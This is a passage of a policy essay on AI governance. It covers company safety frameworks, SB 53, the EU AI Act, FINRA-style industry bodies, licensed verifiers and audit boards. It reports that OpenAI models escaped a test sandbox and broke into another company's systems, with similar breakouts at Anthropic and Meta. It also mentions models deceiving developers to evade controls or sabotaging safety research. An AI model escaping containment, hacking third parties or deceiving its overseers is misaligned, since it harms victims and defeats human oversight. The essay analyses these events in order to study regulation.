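OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and would have borne the burden of a stricter reading. Its best argument is that it wrote the framework and knows what it meant. Authors often understand a rule's purpose better than anyone else, and asking them is usually quicker than going to court. The accountants' committee also works closely with the board that writes the standards, but no company gets to decide what an unclear standard means for its own accounts.

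Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, recalled "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" in a passage that Gallagher quotes. Acknowledging those capabilities could force a company to slow down while its competitors continued. He didn't think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company resisted it.

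OpenAI's internal procedure offers only limited reassurance. A Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without its recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse.

In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that judges should defer to a public agency's reading of its own regulation only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable, official and based on the agency's expertise. The reading must also be a considered judgement, not a convenient position adopted for a lawsuit.

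These conditions are a sensible test of OpenAI's reading, although they don't apply to private companies. The reading was official, reasonable and drew on relevant expertise, and the framework was probably ambiguous enough. The reading is weakest on the last condition, because OpenAI explained its intended meaning in the same document that announced the model's release. Contract law is often stricter with authors. If other methods of interpretation leave a contract unclear, judges may read it against the party that wrote it, which gives that party a reason to write clearly.

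OpenAI could have made its reading much more convincing by publishing it earlier. About ten months before GPT-5.3-Codex came out, the LessWrong post pointed out the uncertainty. OpenAI had no High cyber model then, so a clarification would not have decided whether it could release one.

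## How does a standard keep up with the technology?

OpenAI could have reworded the disputed row within days, because a company can change its own safety framework without outside permission. An international standard can take years to change, and a statute usually falls in between. Tests of dangerous capabilities need fairly frequent revision, since a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year may not do so next year. Company frameworks are the quickest to update, but they are also the easiest for the companies that write them to weaken.

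### Four kinds of text

ISO usually takes about three years to get a standard from proposal to publication. Experts write a draft, and national standards bodies vote on it over twelve weeks and normally get another eight weeks to approve the final version. They then have to review the standard at least every five years and confirm, revise or withdraw it. ISO/IEC 42005, the guide to impact assessments, came out in May 2025, so its first compulsory review may not come until 2030. That wait is tolerable for a guide that mostly lists steps and headings, but a test of an AI system's hacking ability would probably be useless by then.

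| Text | History so far | How it changes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standard (ISO/IEC 42005) | Published May 2025 | Review at least every five years | National standards bodies |
| European harmonised standards for the AI Act | Requested May 2023, due April 2025, late | New draft, public comments, vote, Commission check | CEN and CENELEC, then the Commission |
| Statute (SB 53) | Proposed January 2025, signed September 2025 | A new bill | Legislature and governor |
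| Company framework (Anthropic) | First version September 2023, third major version February 2026 | Whenever the company chooses | The company |

California passed SB 53 in under nine months, which is quick for a legislature. It might be fairer to count about 20 months, starting in February 2024, when Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill's vetoed predecessor, SB 1047. SB 53 also leaves the hard technical choices to developers, so its drafters had much less to settle than a committee writing a test.

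### Europe's late standards

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. That would have given companies over a year to prepare before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems began on 2 August 2026. The two committees missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they set a new target of late 2026 and adopted emergency measures to meet it. A small group of experts could finish delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in the public enquiry could skip the final vote. These measures save months, but they also give dissenting members fewer chances to change or block a text.

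Part of the delay comes from the difficulty of testing AI models. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a standard needs methods that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results, but an AI model can give different answers to the same question. A committee therefore has to decide how much variation is acceptable before it can define a passing result. Models also change after release, so the standard has to specify which updates require a new test.

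In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The start date would have depended on when standards and other support were ready, up to a final deadline, so private committees could have delayed a public law by working slowly. The EU adopted the package in 2026 with fixed dates instead. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

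The EU gave developers of hiring software another 16 months without these duties, largely because a set of formally voluntary standards was late. The missing standards did not make the delay necessary, because developers could have shown compliance by their own methods, or the Commission could have written common specifications itself. Both options would have been harder for small firms and regulators.

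Some delay may be useful. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that some legal uncertainty gives developers, assessors and regulators room to work out what a requirement means in practice. A committee that sets the details before anyone has tried them may choose the wrong ones. This is a good argument for cautious drafting, but meanwhile a job applicant in 2027 gets no protection from the Act's high-risk rules.

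### Are private bodies faster?

Mueller and Yoo expect private standards to adapt faster than government rules, but California wrote and passed a law while CEN and CENELEC, both private organisations, were missing their deadline. The comparison is slightly unfair because they were working to a public request, and every standard has to match particular provisions of the Act and then satisfy Commission officials. A body that chose its own aims would not have had these constraints.

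ISO and the IEC published their AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, before EU lawmakers had formally adopted the AI Act. But the Commission rejected it as a standard for complying with the Act. ISO and the IEC were quick partly because they weren't writing their standard to meet the Act's requirements.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a better comparison, because it also had to fit the AI Act. Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office took nine months to write it and finished in July 2025, about two months late. The code was easier to write than the harmonised standards because it covers far fewer companies and leaves them more discretion over safeguards. But a publicly run process did produce a usable text while the private committees were still drafting.

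On this evidence, Mueller and Yoo's claim seems right for a single company and for standards bodies that can choose a narrow question. It looks much weaker for a standard that has to protect the public and win broad agreement. They concede that standards bodies slow themselves down to stay legitimate, and the European committees had to do so while also satisfying the Commission.

### When a company loosens its own rules

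Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to pause training or delay release if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

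Anthropic gave several reasons. It said tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said governments hadn't introduced the common rules it had hoped for, and that a company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone.

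Kaplan's argument fits the safety-testing game, where a firm that tests while its rival skips testing gets nothing. If one careful company pauses and a careless one takes the lead, the world could end up less safe. But the same argument would justify dropping almost any expensive safeguard, and the company making the argument profits from continuing development. Critics replied that a promise is of little use if the company can withdraw it once it becomes a burden. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

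According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If every company has such a clause, one company's release of such a model can allow all the others to relax their requirements.

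SB 53 does very little to stop a developer from changing its own framework. Under AGORA's text of the law, the developer needs no government approval for a change and has 30 days to publish and justify it. The wording seems to let a company loosen a rule, release a model the next week and explain the change afterwards. Because Anthropic has a separate framework for SB 53, the law may not require it to justify changes to its voluntary policy at all.

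A sensible rule would let a company tighten its framework immediately but require notice and an outsider's approval before it loosened one. Banning loosening altogether would be a mistake, because some safeguards turn out to be useless or block legitimate research. Companies might promise less in the first place if they couldn't easily back out, so somebody other than the company would also have to set the minimum.

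### The incident California's law left out

OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, about seven months after SB 53 took effect, but the law didn't require OpenAI to report it. SB 53 requires developers to report only four kinds of event, which it calls "critical safety incidents".

| What the definition covers | The July incident |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured | No reported death or injury |
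| A catastrophic risk causes harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) | No reported harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round its controls and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | It happened during a test |

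A lawyer could question the last row, since OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the incident fell below the reporting threshold. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these events triggered the law. The public learned about them because the companies chose to disclose them.

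Legislators had a broader text before a late amendment limited some categories of incident to those causing actual harm, so the narrower scope can't be blamed simply on technology changing faster than the law. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, but by September he was calling the choice of the narrower law a mistake.

The law's review procedure wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the Department of Technology's annual recommendations will cover only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and not the definition of "critical safety incident".

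Those three definitions do need watching. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability, a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 could be matched with 4 × 10²⁵ in 2027, and the law would not cover the equally dangerous new model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, notes that DeepSeek's models were already below the threshold, although US government tests found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models. As of late January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be a large frontier developer, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Others may have qualified without publishing the figures that would show it.

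OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, it asked California to require developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger security requirements throughout development. The proposed monitoring duty closely matches the July incident and may be too narrow as a result. It might not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research, because that would harm no third party.

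Governor Gavin Newsom went further in September, when he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, include wider incident reporting and baseline standards that the state would set instead of the companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

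Even a bill that passes quickly may take a while to work. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, some 18 months after the incident, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it urgent. Agencies then need time to prepare. A law signed in September 2026 gives the state until January 2029 to set up a register of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed that law and a companion bill because national and international standards were still developing. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that governments risk locking in a policy that doesn't work if they act early, and leaving people unprotected if they wait.

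### Planning for revision

Nobody can avoid that dilemma entirely, but legislators can limit the damage from mistakes by deciding in advance how to correct them. One way is to pay people to revise standards continuously. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, propose a permanent group of independent researchers to maintain Europe's standards for testing general-purpose models. They warn that rigid standards could do harm by holding back better tests. The group would sit within either a scientific panel or a forum of interested organisations, both advisory bodies that the AI Act already provides for.

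Starting early can matter as much as working fast. Suppose new models beat a hacking test 12 months after it comes into use. If a committee starts work on a replacement only then and takes 36 months, the test is useful for 12 months out of every 48. Cutting the revision to six months raises that to 12 out of 18. A standing taskforce that takes a full year, but begins the next test on the day it publishes the last, leaves no gap. It would still need somebody to adopt its tests promptly, because an advisory group can't require anyone to use them.

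Legislators can also delegate some changes to an agency, but this helps only if they correctly predict which parts of a law will go out of date. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. The final version replaced this power with recommendations that take effect only if the Legislature adopts them, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. Even the draft power wouldn't have closed the gap in OpenAI's case, because it didn't extend to the definition of an incident.

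The EU's AI Act delegates more. The Commission can change the computing threshold for general-purpose models by itself, but Parliament or the member states' governments have three months, extendable to six, to block the change. The same procedure applies whether the Commission raises or lowers the threshold. This is slower than a company editing its website, but it gives elected politicians a chance to object before a rule is weakened.

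Codes of practice are easier to rewrite than statutes because legislators don't have to vote on each version. But a code depends on companies signing it, and a company that dislikes a revision may refuse. The law therefore has to make signing worthwhile. In the EU, signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other developers must prove it another way.

An expiry date forces somebody to review a rule, but its effect depends on what happens if the rule isn't renewed. The White House memorandum on AI purchasing lapses after two years unless officials extend it, so anyone who dislikes it only has to wait. A safety rule could instead become stricter when it expires. If nobody renewed the limit of five simulated break-ins out of ten, developers might have to get approval for every new model until a replacement was ready, which would give them a strong reason to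 help finish the revision on time.

| Mechanism | Staff | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing taskforce | Permanent test designers | Early access to new models; signs that a test has leaked or become too easy | Someone obliged to adopt its proposals or explain why not |
| Delegated rule-making | An agency's own engineers and lawyers | Developers' unpublished results | A statute listing what the agency may change |
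| Code of practice | Independent chairs and a secretariat | Evidence from developers and their critics | A legal advantage for companies that sign |
| Expiry date | A small team to prepare the renewal | A record of how the rule has worked | A body able to renew or replace it in time |
| Review after incidents | Investigators | Reports of near misses as well as injuries | Power to demand reports and reopen the rule |

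Reviews triggered by incidents are probably the most useful of these for AI, because they respond to problems that no drafter foresaw. They are also cheap compared with the sums at stake. The California Legislature's analysis put the Office of Emergency Services' work under SB 53, which includes reading incident reports, in the low millions of dollars a year. The Department of Technology's annual review might cost hundreds of thousands. But the Office's staff can learn only from the reports they receive. From January 2027 the Office must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and under the current definition of such incidents, the summary doesn't have to include the July break-in.

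## Could an industry-run or licensed private body do the job?

Someone has to employ the people who revise tests, read incident reports and rule on unclear wording. In the summer of 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies began to argue for an industry-funded private body. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing before release and a US-led system that could limit access to models it found too dangerous. Researchers had already proposed two other private arrangements, one with competing verifiers that the government licenses and one with a board that writes the rules for AI audits.

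### How FINRA regulates brokers

The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members. A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to join, so a firm that FINRA expels has to leave the business. Its members, about 3,000 firms, pay fees based on their revenue, staff numbers and trading. FINRA keeps the money from fines separate from its ordinary budget, so it has less reason to fine firms just to raise income.

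The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, supervises all of this. To adopt a new rule, FINRA files a draft with the SEC, which normally publishes it for comment before approving or rejecting it. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules. FINRA's examiners inspect firms and can demand records and testimony, and FINRA can bar a broker who refuses. If a firm disputes a charge, a FINRA panel decides first, and the firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the SEC's role a "public backstop".

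FINRA's penalties can be large. In 2021 it fined the share-trading company Robinhood $57 million, its highest fine at the time, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. Robinhood's app had failed on days of heavy trading, and the company had let software approve customers for risky options trading with little human supervision. The fine was about 6% of Robinhood's revenue for the previous year, and 57 times the maximum California can seek for one violation of SB 53.

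### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a similar "Standards Body" for AI on 14 July 2026. It would work under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. The body would classify any model that scored high enough on its chosen benchmarks as "Frontier-class", whatever the model's country of origin. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

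Two of these ideas would improve on California's SB 53. A threshold based on test scores would include dangerous models that were cheap to train, which the law misses. Hassabis also wants the body to replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually to write its own secret tests so that developers can't prepare for them.

The proposal has gaps too. The developer will probably run the benchmarks that determine whether a model is frontier-class, and it may not try very hard to get a high score. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could hand over its model two days before release and still comply with the wording. The review is also tied to release, but one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an unreleased system under test.

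### The White House plan and the Standards Authority

The White House was already considering a similar body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Companies had complained about improvised government action. In June, for instance, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its two newest models. The plan left open what tests the regulator would use, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

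The plan stalled. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against it. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies now intended to set up a body by themselves, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

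Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the proposed authority would write rules for pre-release tests and incident reports, and decide how outside auditors qualify. The companies haven't said how it would enforce the rules. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, adds that the authority would spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The working group hadn't decided who the members would be, or whether the authority should run tests itself or leave them to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The group didn't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations.

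The three companies don't appear to have launched the authority by early December 2026, although they aren't yet late by their own schedule.

As reported, the authority would lack the compulsory membership and public supervisor that give FINRA its power. Without them, members would still face the incentives of the safety-testing game. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues for self-regulatory organisations because AI safety is a collective action problem of this kind, but it also calls for federal supervision. A body that Meta can stay out of, and that any member can leave, would change those incentives much less. It might still help, since a shared format for incident reports is useful even if only three companies adopt it.

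For decades, the American electricity industry's reliability council wrote voluntary standards for running the grid. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken some of those standards. Two years later Congress provided for mandatory standards. An industry-funded body writes and enforces them, and a federal commission approves them. In *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, Covino recommends this system as a model for AI, but only if Congress creates or designates a technically competent public overseer.

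### Licensed verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, starts from two problems. It describes a "technical deficit" in government, because legislatures and agencies struggle to turn public demands into technical requirements quickly, and a "democratic deficit" when companies write the requirements, because they end up making value judgements that belong to the public.

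Under their solution, the government decides what result it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each developer must buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which can use different methods and compete for customers. The government monitors their results and can withdraw a licence. For example, if lawmakers decided that no released model should complete more than five of ten standard break-ins, one licensed firm might inspect a developer's training process and another might attack the finished model.

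Competition between verifiers could improve their methods but also lower their standards. A developer prefers a verifier who is quick and well informed, and may prefer a lenient one even more. The risk of losing its licence is supposed to make leniency too expensive for a verifier. Suppose a lenient verifier wins an extra $4 million of business a year, certifies ten models and misses a serious flaw in two of them. Its licence is worth $50 million in future profits.

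| Share of certificates the government rechecks | Chance per year that it catches the lenient verifier | Expected loss | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | $2.0 million | Yes |
| 5% | 9.6% | $4.8 million | No |

The chance in the second row is 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.2)¹⁰, which optimistically assumes that a recheck always finds an existing flaw. A government that can recheck frontier models reliably has already overcome much of its technical deficit, though rechecking one model in twenty takes far fewer experts than testing them all.

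How the government pays the verifiers also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (2023) uses a game-theoretic model of regulatory markets to compare ways of paying them. Bova, Di Stefano and Han argue in the paper that a bounty for each unsafe system caught would give verifiers little reason to invent better tests, because developers would adjust their behaviour to how hard verifiers look. The three researchers would prefer to reward verifiers by default and withhold the reward from any that miss something they should have found.

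Europe has used licensed private verifiers for medical devices since the 1990s, with mixed results. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before inspections, which TÜV announced in advance. French public inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had noticed unusually many ruptures. By then around 300,000 women had PIP implants. The EU required unannounced visits and tightened its supervision of the verifiers only after the fraud had come to light.

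American states are starting to apply parts of this idea to AI. An Illinois law will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon begin to designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). The California law, SB 813, began in 2025 as a bill that offered certified developers a defence in injury lawsuits. Such a defence could encourage developers to seek certification voluntarily, but it also gives them more reason to want a lenient certifier, because certification protects them when people injured by their products sue.

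### A board for the auditors

A third proposal concerns how auditors work. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) claim that writing AI audit standards without a permanent body behind them is "not just insufficient, but actively harmful". They think it produces a growing number of inconsistent standards that companies can ignore and that soon go out of date. For example, within a year ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and make images, so an audit standard that suited the original product would have missed most of what the later one could do. Outsiders can also change a system's risks. In 2023 programmers released AutoGPT, which linked several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, something no internal audit had tested for.

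Manheim and colleagues want an AI Audit Standards Board to write audit methods and keep revising them, much as private boards write accounting standards. Auditors would look at how a company collects data, trains models and monitors them after release, because some problems can't be seen in the finished model. They would also look at the company's safety culture, as aviation and nuclear inspectors do. People harmed by AI systems would have a say in what auditors examine.

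Calling standards without a board "actively harmful" is probably too strong. An outdated test can give false reassurance, but it can also show that a company did no testing. There is a better case for having a board than for rejecting standards where none exists.

A board that only writes methods also has to rely on auditors to use them. American accounting had this problem until Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and discredited its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The board is a non-profit under SEC supervision that writes auditing standards, inspects the auditors of public companies and can fine them. Its staff found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The staff pick many audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is presumably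 lower. Even so, the auditors were trained professionals working under detailed standards, and they knew that inspectors might check their work.

AI has nothing so developed yet. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, a project meant to turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can check. Such criteria would help auditors, but somebody would still have to inspect the auditors' work.

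### Who would do what

| Function | AI body on FINRA's model | Standards Authority, as reported | Licensed verifiers | Audit standards board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | The body, with the public agency's approval | The authority | Government sets the result; verifiers choose the methods | The board, for audits only |
| Interpreting | The body, then the agency and the courts | Not settled | The verifier, then the licensing agency | The board, for audits only |
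| Checking | The body, with national laboratories | Outside testers and certified auditors; perhaps the authority | Verifiers, whom the government rechecks | Auditors |
| Sanctioning | Fines, or no access to the US market | Not settled | The verifier refuses a certificate; the agency withdraws a licence | Nobody, unless a law adds penalties |
| Revising | The body, perhaps quarterly | The authority | Verifiers revise methods; government revises the result | The board |

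Everyone who proposes these bodies wants better standards but thinks standards alone are not enough. Hassabis mentions model cards as one good practice that frontier developers should adopt, but he also proposes an organisation to test their models. Manheim and colleagues consider the documents almost useless unless somebody maintains them. Even the three companies that plan to do without government oversight want an authority with its own chief executive and certified auditors. The remaining disagreement is about how much public power a private body needs behind it and whether it can be independent of the companies that pay for it.

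### Who pays the examiner

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, compares an industry-funded AI tester to a credit-rating agency. Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agency that rates them, so an agency that gives low ratings can lose customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top rating to huge numbers of mortgage securities. An official inquiry found that 83% of those Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

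The comparison with rating agencies fits licensed verifiers better than it fits a single self-regulatory body. A bank could switch rating agencies, but a broker can't respond to a strict FINRA inspection by hiring a different inspector. If a law required every frontier developer to pay a fixed levy to one body, no developer could bargain over the fee. The Standards Authority would be more exposed because it has three founding companies, and it might lose a third of its budget if one objected to a test result and left.

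FINRA also requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, although the fellows note concerns that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They would go further and have only neutral funders pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment. This split is sensible, but it requires a donor or a government willing to pay every year.

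Licensed verifiers could avoid the rating agencies' problem if someone other than the company being checked assigned them, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar plan, under which a board would have chosen the agency to rate certain new securities. Congress ordered a study instead, and issuers still choose which agencies rate their securities.

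### Access and secrecy

Independent testers also need access to the AI systems they test. The Council's fellows point out that developers currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. FINRA can demand access because a firm that refuses to show its records loses its membership and with it the right to trade. An AI body could have the same power if a law made access a condition of release. Manheim and colleagues argue that testers can have this access without leaking companies' secrets, since financial auditors already see internal records without publishing them.

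Secrets about dangerous capabilities are harder to handle. The fellows write that no FINRA inspection has produced a national-security secret, while an AI tester might find that a model can attack a power grid. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be an obvious target for foreign spies. Hassabis suggests that the body work with national laboratories on national-security tests, which would keep the most sensitive work among people with clearances. The public would then have to accept some results on trust, but it could still learn whether a model had passed, which version the laboratory had tested and whether the developer had released a model that failed.

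### Would rivals and other governments accept it?

Companies outside the founding group are already suspicious. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Standards committees can also favour large companies, but an authority that three competitors fund and whose tests decide who may sell a model would have much more power over newcomers. Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this by exempting models below the frontier, but the exemption would no longer protect a company like Cohere once its models reached the frontier.

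The Council's fellows expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a paper by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who thinks other countries may accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run by the US government alone. Both views could be correct, because other governments might use the body's test results as evidence but make the decision about release themselves.

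### Lessons from finance

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, thinks the companies have drawn the wrong lesson from FINRA. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), he accepts that self-regulatory bodies could be one piece of AI regulation but never all of it, and warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. *The Art of Evading Regulation* (Roosevelt Institute, 2026) quotes him calling self-regulation "a small part of a broader regulatory framework". Ramzanali and Lenhart agree, because FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed as well as rules that the industry wrote. AI has no equivalent body of federal law for a private organisation to enforce.

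FINRA's record is also disputed. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation and found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC supervising it. Bernard Madoff, whose fraud cost investors billions of dollars, had been a prominent member of FINRA's predecessor. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite receiving detailed warnings for years. The case is a reason to doubt that two layers of supervision will catch everything, but not a reason to rely on only one.

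Supporters of self-regulation reply that the public layer may not be available. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge agencies' rules and penalties, and that federal AI policy changes with each president. It concludes that structured self-regulation will become a main form of AI governance in the near term. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under the White House's control. These are good reasons to keep testers at a distance from politicians, but they don't explain what would happen to a company that ignored the testers.

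If Congress did want a public supervisor, it would have trouble choosing one. Lawfare finds drawbacks in all the candidates it considers. The SEC knows how to supervise self-regulatory bodies but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological weapons. The Commerce Department tends to favor industry. A new agency would have the cleanest start but could take years to set up.

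### How much public power can a private body hold?

Frazier sees a serious case for giving private experts substantial authority over AI, because the government lacks expertise and acts slowly. But he warns that this kind of regulation has repeatedly failed and that the US Constitution limits it. Courts generally let a private body exercise governmental powers only if a public agency stays in charge.

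A recent FINRA case shows how strictly courts can apply this condition. FINRA tried to expel a firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the expulsion probably couldn't take effect until the SEC had a chance to review it, because expulsion would put the firm out of business before the review. A private AI body that barred a model from the American market would probably face the same objection. Congress could let an agency confirm or overturn each refusal within a few days, but this would work only if the agency had people who understood the tests.

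The agency may also need power over the rules. In 2022 another appeals court struck down the law behind a private authority for horse-racing safety because the Federal Trade Commission couldn't change the authority's rules. Congress gave the Commission that power within weeks, but appeals courts later disagreed about whether the authority's enforcement powers were lawful. Some conservatives object to such bodies even with an agency in charge. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best* (2026) cites an earlier Examiner article that called them an "administrative state inside the administrative state", but concludes that one may suit AI because ordinary rulemaking is so slow.

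The Standards Authority would avoid the constitutional problem because it would hold no governmental power, but it could face an antitrust challenge. Competitors are usually allowed to agree on how to test a product, but an agreement to delay their products, or to slow development together as Hassabis suggests in an emergency, could look like an illegal restriction of supply. Members of the New York Stock Exchange once agreed on a minimum commission that every customer had to pay. In 1975, after the SEC had abolished those commissions, the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust challenge to them because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. Three AI companies with no public supervisor couldn't rely on that defence.

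## Can public oversight bodies do better?

Most of the private arrangements proposed for AI need a public agency to approve the rules, recheck the work or back up the penalties. That helps only if the agency is competent. Mueller and Yoo's second-best method, which compares institutions as they actually exist, applies as fairly to regulators as to standards bodies, so an agency's record matters as much as its legal powers. The EU has strong powers over frontier developers but has barely begun to use them. Britain has tested more than 30 models without any legal right to access them.

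### What the EU's AI Office can do

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, including the frontier ones. Their developers have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Office couldn't enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. Its powers increase in steps:

1. It can ask a developer for documents and information.
2. If the documents don't show whether the developer complies, or if the model may pose a systemic risk, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer has to give them access, which can extend to the source code.
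3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, or to reduce a serious risk that the tests have revealed.
4. It can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer that breaches its duties, refuses access or gives a misleading answer. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Fines of that size would deter companies much better than California's limit of $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion in revenue gained about $38 million by skipping a test and releasing a model a week early. A fine of 3% of revenue would cost it $600 million, so even a 7% chance of the maximum fine would make skipping the test unprofitable. The same chance would deter the developer with $500 million in revenue, because the gain and the fine are both proportional to revenue.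 Actual fines would probably be lower, since the Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted.

### What the Office has done so far

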